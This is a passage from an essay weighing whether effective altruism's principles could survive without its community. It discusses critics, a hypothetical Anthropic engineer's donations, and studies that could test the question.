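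One of their examples is the word "neglected". Campaigners had applied it to diseases such as leprosy to distinguish them from HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, which got most of the money. In 2015 Max Dalton, who later ran CEA, put both groups into one calculation, because the three big diseases were still underfunded compared with other illnesses. He had studied philosophy, politics and economics, and had never worked on tropical diseases. His definition is reasonable for a donor who wants to know where the next dollar will do most good, but it removed a distinction that specialists had worked hard to establish.

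One interviewee called high expected values "kind of like magic numbers". Another said that trials are expensive and often show barely any effect, and that effective altruists had tired of "that level of rigour". The community also sometimes corrected itself. In 2012 Giving What We Can revised its estimate for deworming after reviewers found serious errors in the outside figures behind it, and in 2022 GiveWell dropped a leading deworming charity from its top list. Taillandier and colleagues conclude that these disputes show a contested practice, not a fundamental flaw in how effective altruists reason. The corrections are examples of truth-seeking, and outsiders helped with them, which is a good sign that truth-seeking could survive without the community.

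Evaluators also have power over the people they judge. Alice Crary argued in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, an essay in Radical Philosophy, that EA's rating groups had become king-makers in animal advocacy, elevating the organisations they considered effective while others lost funds. A wrong rating does more harm when many donors follow it. Ending the community would not solve this, since donors with no friends in the movement have even fewer ways to judge a rating and are more likely to follow it blindly.

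Other critics think that the principles give selfish people an excuse. Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism’s big payday*, writes that a utilitarian can often persuade himself that what he wants is for the general good, especially when the good comes from money. She mentions mansions and luxury vegan restaurants that people have justified as ways of attracting rich converts. Gyauch-Lewis similarly accuses the movement of having justified hoarding wealth.

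People do misuse the principles in this way, but the principles also provide a way to detect the misuse. By GiveWell's estimate, $10 million spent on malaria nets would save about 1,800 lives. A buyer who claims that a $10 million mansion will attract donors would have to show that it will bring in more than $10 million that they would not otherwise have given. Stock's objection is strongest where nobody around the buyer is willing to ask for that calculation, and the only people who might ask often work for the buyer.

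### Who would teach and check each principle

If the groups and forums faded, other people would have to do their work, and they would do it better for some principles than for others.

| Principle | Who could teach it | Who could check it | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope sensitivity | Economists and public health lecturers | Charity evaluators | Grantmakers with cost-effectiveness rules |
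| Impartiality | Philosophers and some religious teachers | Journalists and other critics | Almost nobody |
| Truth-seeking | Universities and good employers | Rival researchers | Editors and some funders |
| Attention to trade-offs | Economists | Anyone who can read a budget | Managers, within one organisation |

Scope sensitivity is the principle least at risk. Health economists already compare treatments by the years of healthy life they save, and a grantmaker can refuse a programme that costs too much. But specialists usually compare programmes within one field. A malaria researcher has no professional reason to ask whether helping hens matters more. Several of the research groups that compared whole causes have closed.

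Outsiders can check whether effective altruists are impartial even if they don't believe in impartiality themselves. Jacobin's charge that effective altruists fund one another relies on the movement's own standard of helping distant strangers. Enforcing impartiality is much harder, because donors choose where their money goes, and an adviser who tells a client that the local museum is a poor choice may lose the client. The pressure to be impartial has to come from friends, colleagues or conscience. Singer observed in 1972 that people give roughly what those around them expect, so impartiality is the principle most likely to weaken if the community does.

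The community's record is most mixed on truth-seeking. It is one of the few places where a person can argue with a vegan, a malaria specialist and an AI researcher who all want to know who is right, but its members also have jobs and friendships that depend on agreeing with each other. Scientists have rivals who gain by proving them wrong. Effective altruists have few such rivals because they all apply to the same few funders. Truth-seeking might therefore improve if some of the community's arguments moved to universities, provided that academics wanted to take them up.

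An organisation with a fixed budget can easily keep paying attention to trade-offs, because managers who overspend on one project have less for the others. Individuals lack this discipline. A well-paid AI researcher can buy a flat, donate and feel generous without ever considering how many lives the money spent on the flat could have saved. A friend who has taken the 10% Pledge makes that question harder to avoid.

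### An employee who has never met an effective altruist

Suppose a new engineer at Anthropic has never been to an EA event. She pledges 10,000 shares, the company adds another 10,000, and at the IPO price her donor-advised fund receives $1.66 million. By GiveWell's estimates, the money would save about 300 lives if she gave it all to the Against Malaria Foundation, or about 470 if she gave it to Helen Keller Intl's vitamin A programme.

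Institutions can do most of the research for her. If she searches for effective charities, she will probably find GiveWell, whose staff have compared more programmes than she ever could, and she can send the money without agreeing to anything. But she has to look first, and she could as easily leave the money in the fund or give it to her old university without anyone at GiveWell knowing she existed.

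Her workplace would probably encourage her to give to something. Stock cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's newly rich staff often discuss where to donate. Stock also mentions a former employee whose interviewer asked if he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He said yes, unsure whether the job depended on it, and resigned before he received any shares. Colleagues like these can pass on an expectation of giving without the habit of comparing charities.

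Suppose the engineer has a 10% chance of funding malaria nets if left alone, and a 30% chance after a good conversation with somebody who knows GiveWell's research. The conversation would save about 60 lives on average. That person might be a colleague, a sister who had read Masley's blog, or a volunteer at a monthly lunch. The community's value to her depends on how likely she is to meet someone like this without it. Her chances are probably better at Anthropic than almost anywhere else, while a newly rich engineer at another company might never have the conversation.

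She would find it harder to compare nets with AI safety. No evaluator can give her a cost per life saved for AI safety, and she would have the same conflict of interest as every donor who holds Anthropic shares. The people most eager to advise her might be raising money for their own projects. She would need several informed people who disagree with each other and have nothing to gain from her decision. A healthy EA group or a good philosophy seminar could offer that, but a group whose organiser needed her donation could not.

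### What evidence would separate these views

Giving What We Can could compare donations from pledgers who have stopped going to events with donations from those who still go. If the principles can survive without the community, people who drift away should go on giving at about the same rate. A fall would be harder to interpret, because some people stop attending because they no longer care about the principles.

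A lottery would avoid that problem. When an introductory course has more applicants than places, organisers could choose at random, then ask everyone three years later about their donations and work. If 5% of those who missed out were giving a tenth of their income, compared with 10% of those who took the course, researchers would need roughly 435 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. CEA's pilot universities had 235 course graduates in 2025, so two years of graduates at that rate would be enough, if there were as many unsuccessful applicants. Reardon would expect a clear difference, while Masley's view does not depend on one, because he is counting on people who read about the ideas elsewhere.

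The same survey could test Besceli's claim that the courses teach conclusions instead of inquiry. Each person would give the best argument for a cause they reject. If course graduates agreed more about which cause comes first but were worse at explaining the alternatives, he would probably be right. Organisers could also see whether people move between causes in every direction, or only towards the causes with the most money. Movement in one direction wouldn't prove much by itself, since the evidence might favour AI.

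Anthropic's staff could provide the best test of the charge that the principles excuse selfishness. From 2027, thousands of people with newly sellable shares will decide how much to give, how quickly and to whom, and only some of them hold EA ideas. If Stock is right, those who hold them should keep at least as much for themselves as their colleagues do, and have better arguments for it. People who joined the movement may have been more generous to begin with, so a researcher would need to ask what each person gave before becoming rich. Most donations from donor-advised funds can stay anonymous, but Daffy, which runs the accounts for Anthropic's staff, could invite staff to take part and publish only the totals.
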